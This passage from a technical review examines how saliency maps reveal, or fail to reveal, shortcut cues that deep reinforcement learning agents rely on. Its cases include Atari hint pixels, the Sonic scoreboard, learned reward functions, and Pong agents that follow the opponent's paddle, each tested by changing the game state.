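*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* planted hints by adding a few pixels to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each hint pixel stood for one action, and in every frame the brightest one marked the move that a strong "expert" agent would most likely make. The researchers trained new networks to predict the expert's moves from these frames. They trained control networks the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these networks had to use the ball, the paddle and other parts of the game. Training stopped after 3 million frames, by which time every agent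 scored at or above human level on average. The two groups looked the same in play, but their blur maps differed clearly in all three games.

This result is convincing because the control group's frames also contained hint pixels. A method that merely marks small bright spots would have highlighted them in both groups.

A small calculation shows why the blur method does well here. Suppose a game has four actions and a network copies the hint by adding $\beta$ to the logit of the marked action. To pick that action with probability 0.99, it needs $e^\beta/(e^\beta+3)=0.99$, so $\beta\approx5.7$. If blurring makes the four pixels look alike, each logit gets $\beta/4$ instead, and the actor's saliency score is

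$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\beta^2\Big[\big(\tfrac34\big)^2+3\big(\tfrac14\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac38\beta^2\approx12.$$

In a control network, $\beta$ and the score should both be near zero. But the formula squares the change in the logits, so a cue with a tenth of this influence would score only about 0.12 and could easily be missed next to an important object.

The planted hints were about as influential as a cue can be, because the networks learned by imitation, not from reward, and the hint showed the expert's most likely move in every frame. A cue in an ordinary game seldom matches the best action so exactly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted irrelevant cues in the prompts of agents that learn from reward when to call a tool. The agents relied more on a cue the better it correlated with the task, and the shortcut largely disappeared below a correlation of about 80 percent. The Atari experiment therefore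 shows that saliency maps can expose a dominant cue, but not how well they expose one that an agent uses only some of the time.

The experimenters also knew where to look because they had set up the cheating themselves, although a blog post by Greydanus, the lead author, introduces the experiment as a way of catching cheaters. A survey of 31 students tests whether people who had not set up the cheating notice it. The team did not report giving the trained agents false hints, which would have measured how much their play depended on the true ones.

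### The Sonic scoreboard

Song and colleagues found a cue in Sonic the Hedgehog that nobody had planted. They trained an agent on 47 levels, rewarding it for moving the character to the right, until it reached a reward of 5,000. Blur maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures.

As early as 2016, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor pointed out that the second screen of Breakout differs from the first only in the score, and they took gradient maps as evidence that a deep Q-network based its estimates on the score pixels. They did not test this, but they suggested training an agent that never receives those pixels, in a passage that Atrey and colleagues quote.

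Song and colleagues did something similar for Sonic. They also tried the reverse, training an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a training reward of 5,000. This agent could not see the character, the ground or the enemies, so it could succeed only by learning which buttons to press at each reading of the display. That works because the game responds the same way every time. The display is therefore a plausible shortcut, but an agent that sees the whole picture could still ignore it.

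In the other test, Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and measured reward on 11 unseen levels. With NatureCNN, a simple network from early Atari research, average test reward rose 8 percent, from 1,052 to 1,141. With IMPALA, a somewhat larger network, it rose 11 percent, from 1,130 to 1,250. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless there were very few runs. With three runs per condition, for example, the standard error of each difference would be about 33.

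The agents scored 5,000 in training and about 1,100 on new levels. Covering the scoreboard closed only 2 percent of that gap for NatureCNN and 3 percent for IMPALA. This comparison is rough because the test levels may not offer the same amount of reward as the training levels.

One explanation is that the scoreboard did little harm and the agents failed mainly because they had never learned to handle unfamiliar terrain. Another is that the new agents replaced the scoreboard with a different shortcut. The maps had also highlighted the clouds and textures, which the black rectangle did not cover. If the agents could use the clouds just as well as the timer, covering the timer would not help, even if the original agent had relied on it completely.

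Retraining cannot distinguish between these explanations because it produces a different agent. It measures how much harm the scoreboard did by being available during training. Measuring how much the original agent relied on the scoreboard would require changing the display while that agent played. A sharp loss of reward on the familiar levels would directly confirm the saliency map.

*ReCCoVER* (2022) makes retraining a more general test by training policies that ignore chosen features and running them in alternative environments where the original policy fails. If a policy behaves correctly there without a feature, that feature probably caused the failure. By this standard, the scoreboard was at most a small part of the problem in Sonic, because agents trained without it still did poorly on new levels.

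*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* made a more direct test in Breakout by changing the picture for agents that had trained on the normal one. It compared ten agents from each of four algorithms. The researchers added up the relevance of the pixels in each object rather than judging heat maps by eye. In all four algorithms, the score display and the bricks lost relevance early in training, while the ball and paddle gained it. The bricks later regained relevance in DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, and ended up with about 60 percent of the total. They ended up with about 20 percent in A2C and PPO, which train an actor and a critic.

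The researchers then recoloured the bricks, which eliminated almost all of the reward of DQN and QR-DQN agents at some stages of training but barely affected A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four. The maps had correctly indicated which change would reduce reward and for which agents. They had not shown that these agents were sensitive to colour in particular, since high relevance for the bricks could equally have reflected their positions. The result does not refute the older suspicion about Breakout's score, which concerned what happens once an agent reaches the second screen.

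### Learned reward functions

A shortcut can also enter before the agent starts learning. When designers cannot write down a reward, they can train a network to predict it from examples or human judgments, then train an agent on those predictions. If the network relies on a spurious feature, the agent may learn to pursue the wrong thing. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency maps to such networks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They expect goals to remain easier to understand than the means of achieving them, and borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in a strange city can predict that the car will arrive at the airport but not which turns the driver will take.

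Michaud and colleagues' simplest example is an 11-by-11 grid world with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent moves onto the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from two pictures, one before a move and one after. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, so calculating the reward the way the game's code does requires the first picture, which shows where the goal was. But the gradient map was nearly dark over the first picture and bright over the second.

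From this, the researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to predict a reward of 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. They tested this guess with images that the game would never produce. When they deleted the goal, the network predicted a reward of about 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals on the board and the agent standing on one, the network predicted about 0. With many goals, it predicted a large negative number.

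The researchers reached a correct and surprising hypothesis because one region of the saliency map stayed dark. They could recognize this as odd only because they knew how the game calculates reward.

Even so, in a new version of the game with a goal in both corners, agents trained on the faulty reward function did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. This is because only comparisons between rewards affect an agent's behavior. If the predicted reward is roughly $1-g$, where $g$ is the number of visible goals, adding a second goal lowers every prediction by 1, but standing on a goal still earns more than standing elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues describe a change that would be disastrous, adding an object that removes every goal from the board when touched. An agent trained on the faulty reward would go straight to the object and earn a true reward of zero.

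They then trained networks on two Atari games to predict from the four latest frames whether the player had just scored. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the blur map most consistently highlighted the score display, while in Breakout it highlighted the ball. The maps differ because the games update their score displays at different times. Seaquest updates its display when it gives the reward, so a network can detect a point by checking whether the score pixels have changed, without being able to read the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help with the prediction.

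To check the maps, Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the picture without retraining the reward networks. In line with the maps, the Breakout network still gave the right rewards at the right times, while the Seaquest network's predictions became much noisier.

The researchers then trained agents in each version of the game, using either the true reward or a learned one. All the learned reward functions had been trained with the score visible. The table shows how many points the agents earned under the true reward.

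| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

When the score was removed, agents trained on the learned reward lost 24 percent in Seaquest and 37 percent in Breakout. If the maps predicted the quality of the resulting agents, the loss should have been much larger in Seaquest than in Breakout. Agents trained on the true reward also lost points, so it is fairer to compare the learned reward with the true one. In Seaquest, the learned reward was 41 percent as good as the true one with the score shown and 58 percent as good with it removed. In Breakout, the figure fell slightly, from 39 to 35 percent. The table does not measure variation between runs, so these differences may be partly chance,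 but nothing in it suggests that losing the highlighted cue ruined the Seaquest reward.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency can predict when a reward function's output will change, but not whether the change will affect the policy that an agent learns from it. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the output enormously and leaves the best policy as it was, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best outcomes can alter behaviour completely. A standard result called potential shaping gives a less obvious example. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount. Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

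$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of an episode, the total added reward depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. So if $\Phi$ depended on the on-screen score, a saliency map of the reward would highlight the score even though the best policy is the same with and without the added term.

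Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods flag many differences that turn out not to matter. They also warn that the methods may miss some problems, so a clean map does not prove that there are none.

Some newer work examines a reward network's internal activity instead of its input. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into a small number of active features. It finds a recognizable pattern in these features that marks unstable judgments, and uses the pattern to detect and correct those judgments without retraining the reward model.

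### Mountains and sky in Enduro

There is weaker evidence that an agent relied on background cues in Enduro, a racing game in which the player overtakes other cars. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* shows a saliency map for the actor that highlights distant mountains but not a nearby car that the agent should be avoiding. The researchers presume that the agent was using the mountains to navigate. This agent never reached human level, so the map suggests a possible reason for its poor play but doesn't expose a shortcut that good performance had hidden.

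In 2018 Zhao Yang and colleagues made a related claim, that an agent recognized dawn from the light grey sky and orange mountains and prepared for the start of a new race day. Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims that no experiment had tested. In principle, a simple test would be to show the dawn colours at another time of day and see whether the agent prepares for a race. Even if it did, the colours would not be a spurious feature, because in this game they do signal the next race.

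Enduro's score display gives a clearer lesson, because some maps separate the estimate of future reward from the choice of action. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a Q-network that adds together a value $V$ for the situation and an advantage $A$ for each of its $n$ actions:

$$Q(s,u)=V(s)+A(s,u)-\frac1n\sum_{u'}A(s,u').$$

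The gradient map of the state value $V$ highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The map of the advantage $A$ was nearly blank when the road was clear and lit up when a car was immediately ahead. Since $V$ adds the same amount to every action's value, the highlighted score is not evidence that the agent used it to steer.

### Why these cues were easy to recognize

The planted hints, the Sonic scoreboard and the Seaquest score are all small and stay in one place, so the influence of each forms a compact spot that stands out on a saliency map. They also appear in practically every frame, so a viewer does not need to find the right moment. And a person who sees the spot knows at once that a good player does not need what is there.

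Work on image classifiers suggests that these properties matter. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the researchers knew which cue to look for, attribution maps could reveal reliance on the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blurred background. The clouds in Sonic are more like the blurred background than the tag. Song and colleagues noticed the clouds but followed up only on the scoreboard, which is also much easier to cover with a rectangle.

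Viewers rely heavily on their knowledge of a game to judge whether a saliency map shows a fault. Atrey and colleagues observed that the score in Amidar, a maze game, was as bright on the map as the player's own character. This looks suspicious because nobody needs the score to find a way through a maze. Seaquest also has a fixed display, a bar at the bottom of the screen that shows how much oxygen the submarine has left. Nikulin and colleagues reported in 2019 that their agent's map lit up around this bar when oxygen ran low, just before the submarine rose to refill its supply. A person who did not know the rules could mistake this for the same fault as reliance on the score, when the real fault would be to ignore the bar. That year, Rupprecht and colleagues examined a different Seaquest agent by generating images of game states in which it rated particular actions highly. The images suggested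 that the agent had not learned to surface when oxygen was low, and when the researchers let it play, it died mostly of suffocation.

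## Testing a saliency map by changing the game state

People who see a highlighted score or oxygen bar often explain what the agent is doing with it. Atrey and colleagues looked at how often anyone checks such explanations. From 90 papers citing the work that introduced four kinds of saliency map, they picked out 11 that used a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims about what the agent was focusing on, all based on the highlighted region, and 40 of the claims also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The papers reported further experiments for only 3 of the claims.

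One of the three was the claim about the Seaquest agent that suffocated. The other two came from Annasamy and Sycara in 2019, whose maps suggested that their agents had memorized positions. In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

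Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One, based on a saliency map of Seaquest, is that the agent notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious experiment could show the agent is not "misunderstanding" anything. It would be easy to check the plainer claim that the agent shoots at divers as readily as at enemies.

### From a highlighted region to a testable claim

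Atrey and colleagues propose a template for such claims:

$$\{X\}\ \text{is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{B\}.$$

Here $X$ is a set of things in the picture, $R$ is what the network has supposedly learned to represent, and $B$ is observable behaviour. They argue that if the agent has learned $R$, then $X$ should remain salient when the game changes in ways that don't affect the relevant meaning.

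To test this, they change the hidden state of the game and let the game draw the new picture. They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- A *distortion* changes pixels but not the state of the game. Most saliency methods work this way.
- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state but keeps the concept under test, for example by reflecting a scene across a line of symmetry.
- A *fat-hand* intervention changes the concept along with everything else. Teleporting the player to a new position is their example.

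Whether a change to the game state is a good test depends on the claim being tested. Moving the player is a poor way to test whether the agent responds to one enemy, because it changes the player's distance to every enemy.

*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rebuilds Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a researcher can pause a game, rewrite its state and resume play, which the original Atari console does not allow. Atrey and colleagues used A2C to train agents on the Toybox versions of Breakout and Amidar. They drew gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps, and defined an object's salience as the average brightness of the map in a box around the object.

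### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Clearing one column opens a tunnel to the space above the bricks, where the ball can bounce around and destroy many of them quickly. Trained agents often open tunnels, and saliency maps often highlight that area, so many people have concluded that agents make tunnels on purpose. In the template, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

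Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways, including the tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not return. It also did not return when they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together, which leaves the player with the same problem in mirror image.

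The tunnel's brightness in the original frame's saliency map therefore depended on where the tunnel was. This rules out the general claim that the agent recognizes tunnels wherever they appear, but it may still have learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the screen. An agent that had usually opened its tunnels on one side would have had little reason to learn about tunnels on the other.

Huber and colleagues object more generally that when a hypothesis taken from a map fails, the test does not show whether the map misrepresented the network or the person misread an accurate map. The reflected frames narrow this down a little. Blurring treats left and right alike, so the asymmetry must come from the network, but it could still be an asymmetry in logits that doesn't affect the agent's moves.

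Watching what the agent does avoids this problem. Tosch and colleagues gave a Breakout agent boards in which a single brick blocked an otherwise finished tunnel, one board for each brick, and timed how long the brick survived. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have removed the last brick quickly wherever it was. This agent cleared one central column very quickly and a few neighbouring bricks somewhat more slowly, but the rest all took about equally long. It sent the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged. The agent was trained with PPO, so the result does not settle what the A2C agent was doing, but it does show that tunnels can appear without aiming, because a ball that keeps hitting the same place will eventually make a hole.

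Another claim in the survey is that a Space Invaders agent, whose saliency map highlighted the area above its ship, might be checking whether a shield protected it. Tosch and colleagues used the same tool to remove two of the three shields, or all of them, and their own agent did not change where it preferred to stand.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues thought of two reasons why the score display might be bright on the saliency map. The agent might associate a rising score with more reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move, which would work because the game runs the same way every time.

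They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 runs. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the salience of the score, both relative to normal play.

| Change to the displayed score | Object-masking maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
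| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four changes altered the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the two that made the score jump about clearly damaged its play. Yet the score stayed about as salient as before. Even the largest correlation in the table accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation. (According to the main text, all but one of the object-masking correlations are insignificant, but in the full results only the fixed-score correlation is.) The weak correlations may be partly an artefact, because after a death the calculation froze the reward and set the salience to zero, so both fell together below what they would normally have been.

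The map did correctly highlight the score display, since changing that display changed how the agent performed. The actor must therefore have responded to the display, directly or through layers it shares with the critic. Huber and colleagues could not conclude this much from the highlighted score in Pac-Man. A researcher who tested the score display because the map highlighted it would have found a real dependence.

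But the map did not show how strong the dependence was or what the agent used the score for. A small example shows why it could not. Suppose an agent can turn left or right, and some scores add 3 to the logit for left while others add 3 to the logit for right. If blurring the display removes the 3, the blur formula gives

$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\cdot 3^2=4.5$$

for every score. The map looks the same throughout, while the probability of turning left is 95 percent for some scores and 5 percent for others. Salience measures how much the output changes when the display is unreadable. It does not record which action a particular score favours.

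The rewards do not show how the agent used the score, either. If it chose its moves from the exact score, a frozen display should have been as harmful as a jumping one, yet Atrey and colleagues single out the jumping scores. The sudden changes may have caused the harm, since Atari networks usually receive several successive frames and this one had not been trained on scores that jumped up and down. Reward is also a crude measure of how much the agent depended on the display. In a maze that always runs the same way, one wrong turn can take an agent off a memorized route and kill it, so even a slight dependence could greatly reduce its reward. Comparing action probabilities for the same frame with different scores would have been a more direct test. Changing an equally large region that was dark on the saliency map would also have helped show whether the agent could tolerate any change at all.

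### Enemies in Amidar

The third case looked much less suspicious. The saliency map seemed to highlight enemies as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them.

Atrey and colleagues first measured the distance and salience of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. In the object-masking maps, the correlations between distance and salience ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. They then moved salient enemies nearer or farther away, and the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04.

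In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five correlations between an enemy's distance and its brightness were between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies were somewhat brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the relation largely disappeared, and only one enemy still showed a statistically significant correlation, of −0.13. Something else that varied during play, such as the stage of the game or the player's position in the maze, may have produced the pattern. Someone who only watched the maps would probably have been wrong to conclude that distance caused the difference in brightness.

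Tosch and colleagues tested whether an agent had learned to avoid enemies. They took an A2C agent trained on their version of Amidar, where enemies follow fixed loops, and made the enemies move by a different rule, turn at random, or chase the player on sight. The player can jump past enemies a limited number of times, and with jumps available the agent did surprisingly well even when enemies started close by. In the same test without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the one from training. Tosch and colleagues conclude that their agents may have memorized the enemies' paths more than they learned to avoid enemies. This is a shortcut in the sense used here, and it would also explain why distance had so little effect on salience. A map that highlights the enemies looks equally reasonable whether the agent avoids them or has memorized their paths.

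### Measuring attention over training

Other researchers have tried to make maps less dependent on a viewer's impression by quantifying them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to agents learning Breakout. They divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average over the whole frame. Across six training runs, relevance shifted from the ball to the paddle and finally to the corners where the agent dug tunnels. They interpreted this shift as strategic behaviour unfolding. The measurements show a change in what influenced the network, but the experiments with moved bricks cast doubt on inferring a strategy from that change.

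*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared blur maps of PPO agents with a model of where expert players look in six Atari games. The average correlation between the two rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards, in step with the game score. But agents could still make bad moves when their maps were similar to human attention. Just before agents lost a life in Ms. Pac-Man, their maps matched the human model more closely than usual, and in one example the map highlighted the approaching ghost that the agent then ran into.

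Comparing saliency maps with human gaze is also a weak way to detect shortcuts. Guo and colleagues' second measure, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, mainly penalizes an agent for neglecting what humans look at. If a map gives a fifth of its total weight to a useless score display and otherwise matches human gaze perfectly, its divergence is $-\ln 0.8\approx0.22$. Their gaze model, which they consider accurate, has a divergence of 1.41 from real human gaze. An agent could therefore rely substantially on a shortcut and still get an excellent result.

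*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the Breakout recolouring test, goes furthest in combining measurement with experiment. It computes a profile that gives each object $o$ the score

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ \sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o}R^{(k)}_p(x).$$

Here $X$ is a set of 50 frames, and $S$ contains the neurons in the last hidden layer that together carry at least 90 percent of the relevance for the output. $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $R^{(k)}_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron, and $P_o$ is the set of pixels belonging to the object. Because the frames stay the same throughout training, any change in the profile must come from the network. The researchers then compare profiles across training conditions, test the agents' behaviour, and repeat the main measurements with other saliency methods.

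In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. A follow-up experiment varied the size of the buffer of past experience on which both algorithms repeatedly train. Enlarging the buffer from 100 stored steps to a million raised the bricks' share of relevance from about 25 to about 60 percent. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour. In Breakout, unlike in Amidar, higher relevance on the saliency map therefore went with greater dependence in behaviour. The evidence is thin, because there were only three agents per buffer size and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

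A second experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball earned reward, and in another the agent also gained points for hitting the second. The researchers gave 20 agents of each type 100 trials in which they could reach one ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the higher relevance, and swapping the colours did not change this. The second ball still had some relevance for agents that had never earned anything from it, and they sometimes chased it.

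This comes close to predicting a proxy goal from a map, and it worked because the two balls were separate, labelled objects that the agent could choose between. It is less clear why agents chased a worthless ball. Both balls started in the middle and moved at the same speed in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so at first they mirrored each other. Agents may have used the second ball to infer the position of the first.

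The last experiment involved a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, and the agent relied more on its sense of the arm's position than on vision. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, the buttons had significantly more relevance for these agents. A repeat with gradient maps showed the same trend but was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that the original agents had overfitted to the fixed locations. This is plausible, but distinguishing it from other explanations would require moving the buttons for an agent trained only with fixed ones.

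Several features of the profile limit its use for finding shortcuts. Someone has to label the objects in advance, and a direction, distance or speed is hard to label. Every frame must contain all the objects, which excludes frames where one cue appears without another. In A2C and PPO, the actor and critic share the layer from which the profile starts, so the profile does not separate influence on actions from influence on value. An object's size can also affect its share of the profile. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised the ball's share before the agent had learned anything.

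The rule for passing relevance backward also hides some influences, because in the Atari and Pong experiments it counted only positive contributions. For the earlier critic $V=a\,c+(1-a)\,w$ with $a=\tfrac32$, the rule drops the wall's contribution of −0.5 and gives the coin all the relevance. It gives the same result when $a=1$, where the wall has no influence.

### What a test requires, and what is possible without a simulator

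A full test needs a game whose state the researcher can edit and a specific idea of what to change. Editable games have become more common. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the original Atari games without their source code by overwriting the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Finding the right cells takes some investigation. Pong stores the opponent's paddle position in two places, and overwriting one of them has no effect because the game immediately restores it.

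A researcher who cannot change the game state can still edit the images the agent sees. Atrey and colleagues note that all their brick experiments could have been done this way, though with more effort. Image editing works best for things that don't affect the rest of the game. In Amidar, painting new digits over the score in every frame would be practically the same as changing the displayed score. A painted enemy cannot catch the player, so a researcher can use it to test how the agent reacts in one frame but not how the game would continue. Lapuschkin and colleagues used edited images to check an image classifier whose heat maps highlighted a source tag in the corner of horse photographs. Cutting out the tag weakened the horse classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from car to horse.

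Another option is to put the agent in unfamiliar situations that arise in actual play. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) did this in Amidar by starting agents from positions that human players or other agents had reached. This disrupts a memorized routine, but it cannot separate two cues that always appear together in the game.

The easiest check is to measure whether the supposed relation exists in ordinary play, as with the distance to the enemies. If it doesn't, that is strong evidence against the claim, although two opposing influences could in principle cancel out. Finding the relation does little to confirm the claim, as the blur maps in Amidar showed. Agents with memory are harder to test because the effects of one intervention can carry over into the next.

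These tests help only if someone thinks of the right thing to change. Heat maps can suggest candidates, but people can only look at so many. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a method that sorts large numbers of heat maps into clusters, so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each. They used it to find that a second image classifier recognized aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added at the edges to make pictures square. They had missed this earlier when they looked through the heat maps for all 20 types of object by eye.

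## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

The usual saliency maps of Pong highlight the ball and the two paddles, which a good player would also watch, so they give a viewer little reason to suspect a shortcut.

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, the computer moves the left-hand one, and each tries to hit a ball past the other. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so scores run from −21 to 21. The computer moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it, so the left paddle stays close to the ball's height, with a short delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the left paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore return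 most balls by keeping its paddle level with its opponent's. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on screen.

### A map with the right objects in it

Delfosse and colleagues drew importance maps (also called saliency maps) for Pong agents trained with PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as did maps published by Weitkamp and colleagues in 2018. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) write that the agent actually uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, and that such maps mislead viewers into thinking it attends to every relevant object. The maps look consistent with sound play, since a player needs to reach the ball and wants to hit it away from the opponent.

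The blur map highlighted the opponent's paddle but didn't show how the agent used it. Suppose the opponent's paddle moves up. An agent that aims away from it will try to hit the ball lower, while an agent that uses it as a stand-in for the ball will move its own paddle up. The paddle would be bright in both cases because a blur map squares the change in the output, which removes its sign.

A heat map that highlights the ball is also weak evidence that the agent tracks the ball's height. The agent could use the ball's horizontal position to time its movements and take the height from the opponent's paddle. The same pixels carry both of the ball's coordinates, and the heat map doesn't show which one the agent uses. The agent could also blend the ball's height and the paddle's height in any proportion, because ordinary Pong rewards nearly every blend equally, as with the coin and the wall.

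The Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* produced quite a different map. It beat the computer more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the computer could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the ball was approaching, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. After the agent hit the winning shot, the map centred entirely on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent by learning a precise series of actions that works because the ball and the opponent behave deterministically.

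The two agents may have relied on different information. Delfosse and colleagues used a version of the game that repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so a memorized series of moves would soon fail and the agent would have to keep watching the screen. The earlier agent also had a memory, and blurring the current frame doesn't erase it, so its map may understate the importance of both the ball and the opponent. Under either interpretation, the agent would be expected to struggle against an opponent that behaves differently, but only the later interpretation identifies the cue the agent uses.

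### Reading the shortcut in a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues found the cue using a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent (SCoBot), which can act only on named quantities. An object extractor lists the objects in a frame with their properties, such as size, colour, and current and previous position. A fixed set of functions then turns this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these numbers. An algorithm called VIPER then trains a decision tree to imitate the network, and the tree replaces the network as the policy.

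Each fork in the tree compares one quantity with a threshold, so a person can follow the path to any decision. In Skiing, for example, a SCoBot steered right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers looked closely at how the opponent moves and discovered the correlation only after seeing this.

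The tree exactly describes the SCoBot that plays with it, but it may not exactly describe the network it imitates. VIPER fits the tree to examples of the network's choices, and in ordinary Pong the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost interchangeable. The tree could therefore compare the paddles even if the network had used the ball. The tree is even weaker evidence about a separate agent that plays from pixels, and finding out what that agent relies on required changing the game.

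### Hiding or freezing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues first made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. On ordinary Pong, the pixel-based PPO agents averaged 16.4 points and the SCoBots 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both fell to the level of random play, about −20.7. DQN agents' scores fell similarly.

The researchers then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These could play with or without a visible opponent, so the ball alone provides enough information. They scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, about the same as the SCoBots that relied on the opponent's paddle, so nobody could have told the two apart by the usual score. Agents trained with an extra reward for staying level with the ball also did not need to see the opponent.

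Hiding the opponent might make a pixel-based agent play badly even if it normally follows the ball, because its training included no screens with only one paddle. The HackAtari variation "LazyEnemy" is a fairer test because it leaves both paddles visible and breaks only the relation between the opponent and the ball. While the ball's horizontal speed in memory shows that the ball is heading for the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stays where it hit the ball until the agent hits it back.

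An agent that copies the opponent's height would then wait at the height where the ball started. Its paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it should reach only balls that arrive within about 8 pixels of that height, out of the 156 pixels the paddle can travel. It should return flat shots and miss most steep ones. An agent that follows the ball should do at least as well as before, since the opponent now starts moving later.

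Blüml and colleagues ran this test on six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, its relatives M-DQN, i-DQN and C51, and two actor-critic methods, PPO and IMPALA. Two more PPO agents saw masks that keep the game's objects and remove the background. The researchers measured the change in score relative to random play:

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M_{\rm mod}-R_{\rm mod})-(M_{\rm orig}-R_{\rm orig})}{|M_{\rm orig}-R_{\rm orig}|}.$$

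Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, in the modified and original games. $R$ is −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the rounded scores.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
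| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO, object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| PPO, binary masks | 19 | 12 | −18% |
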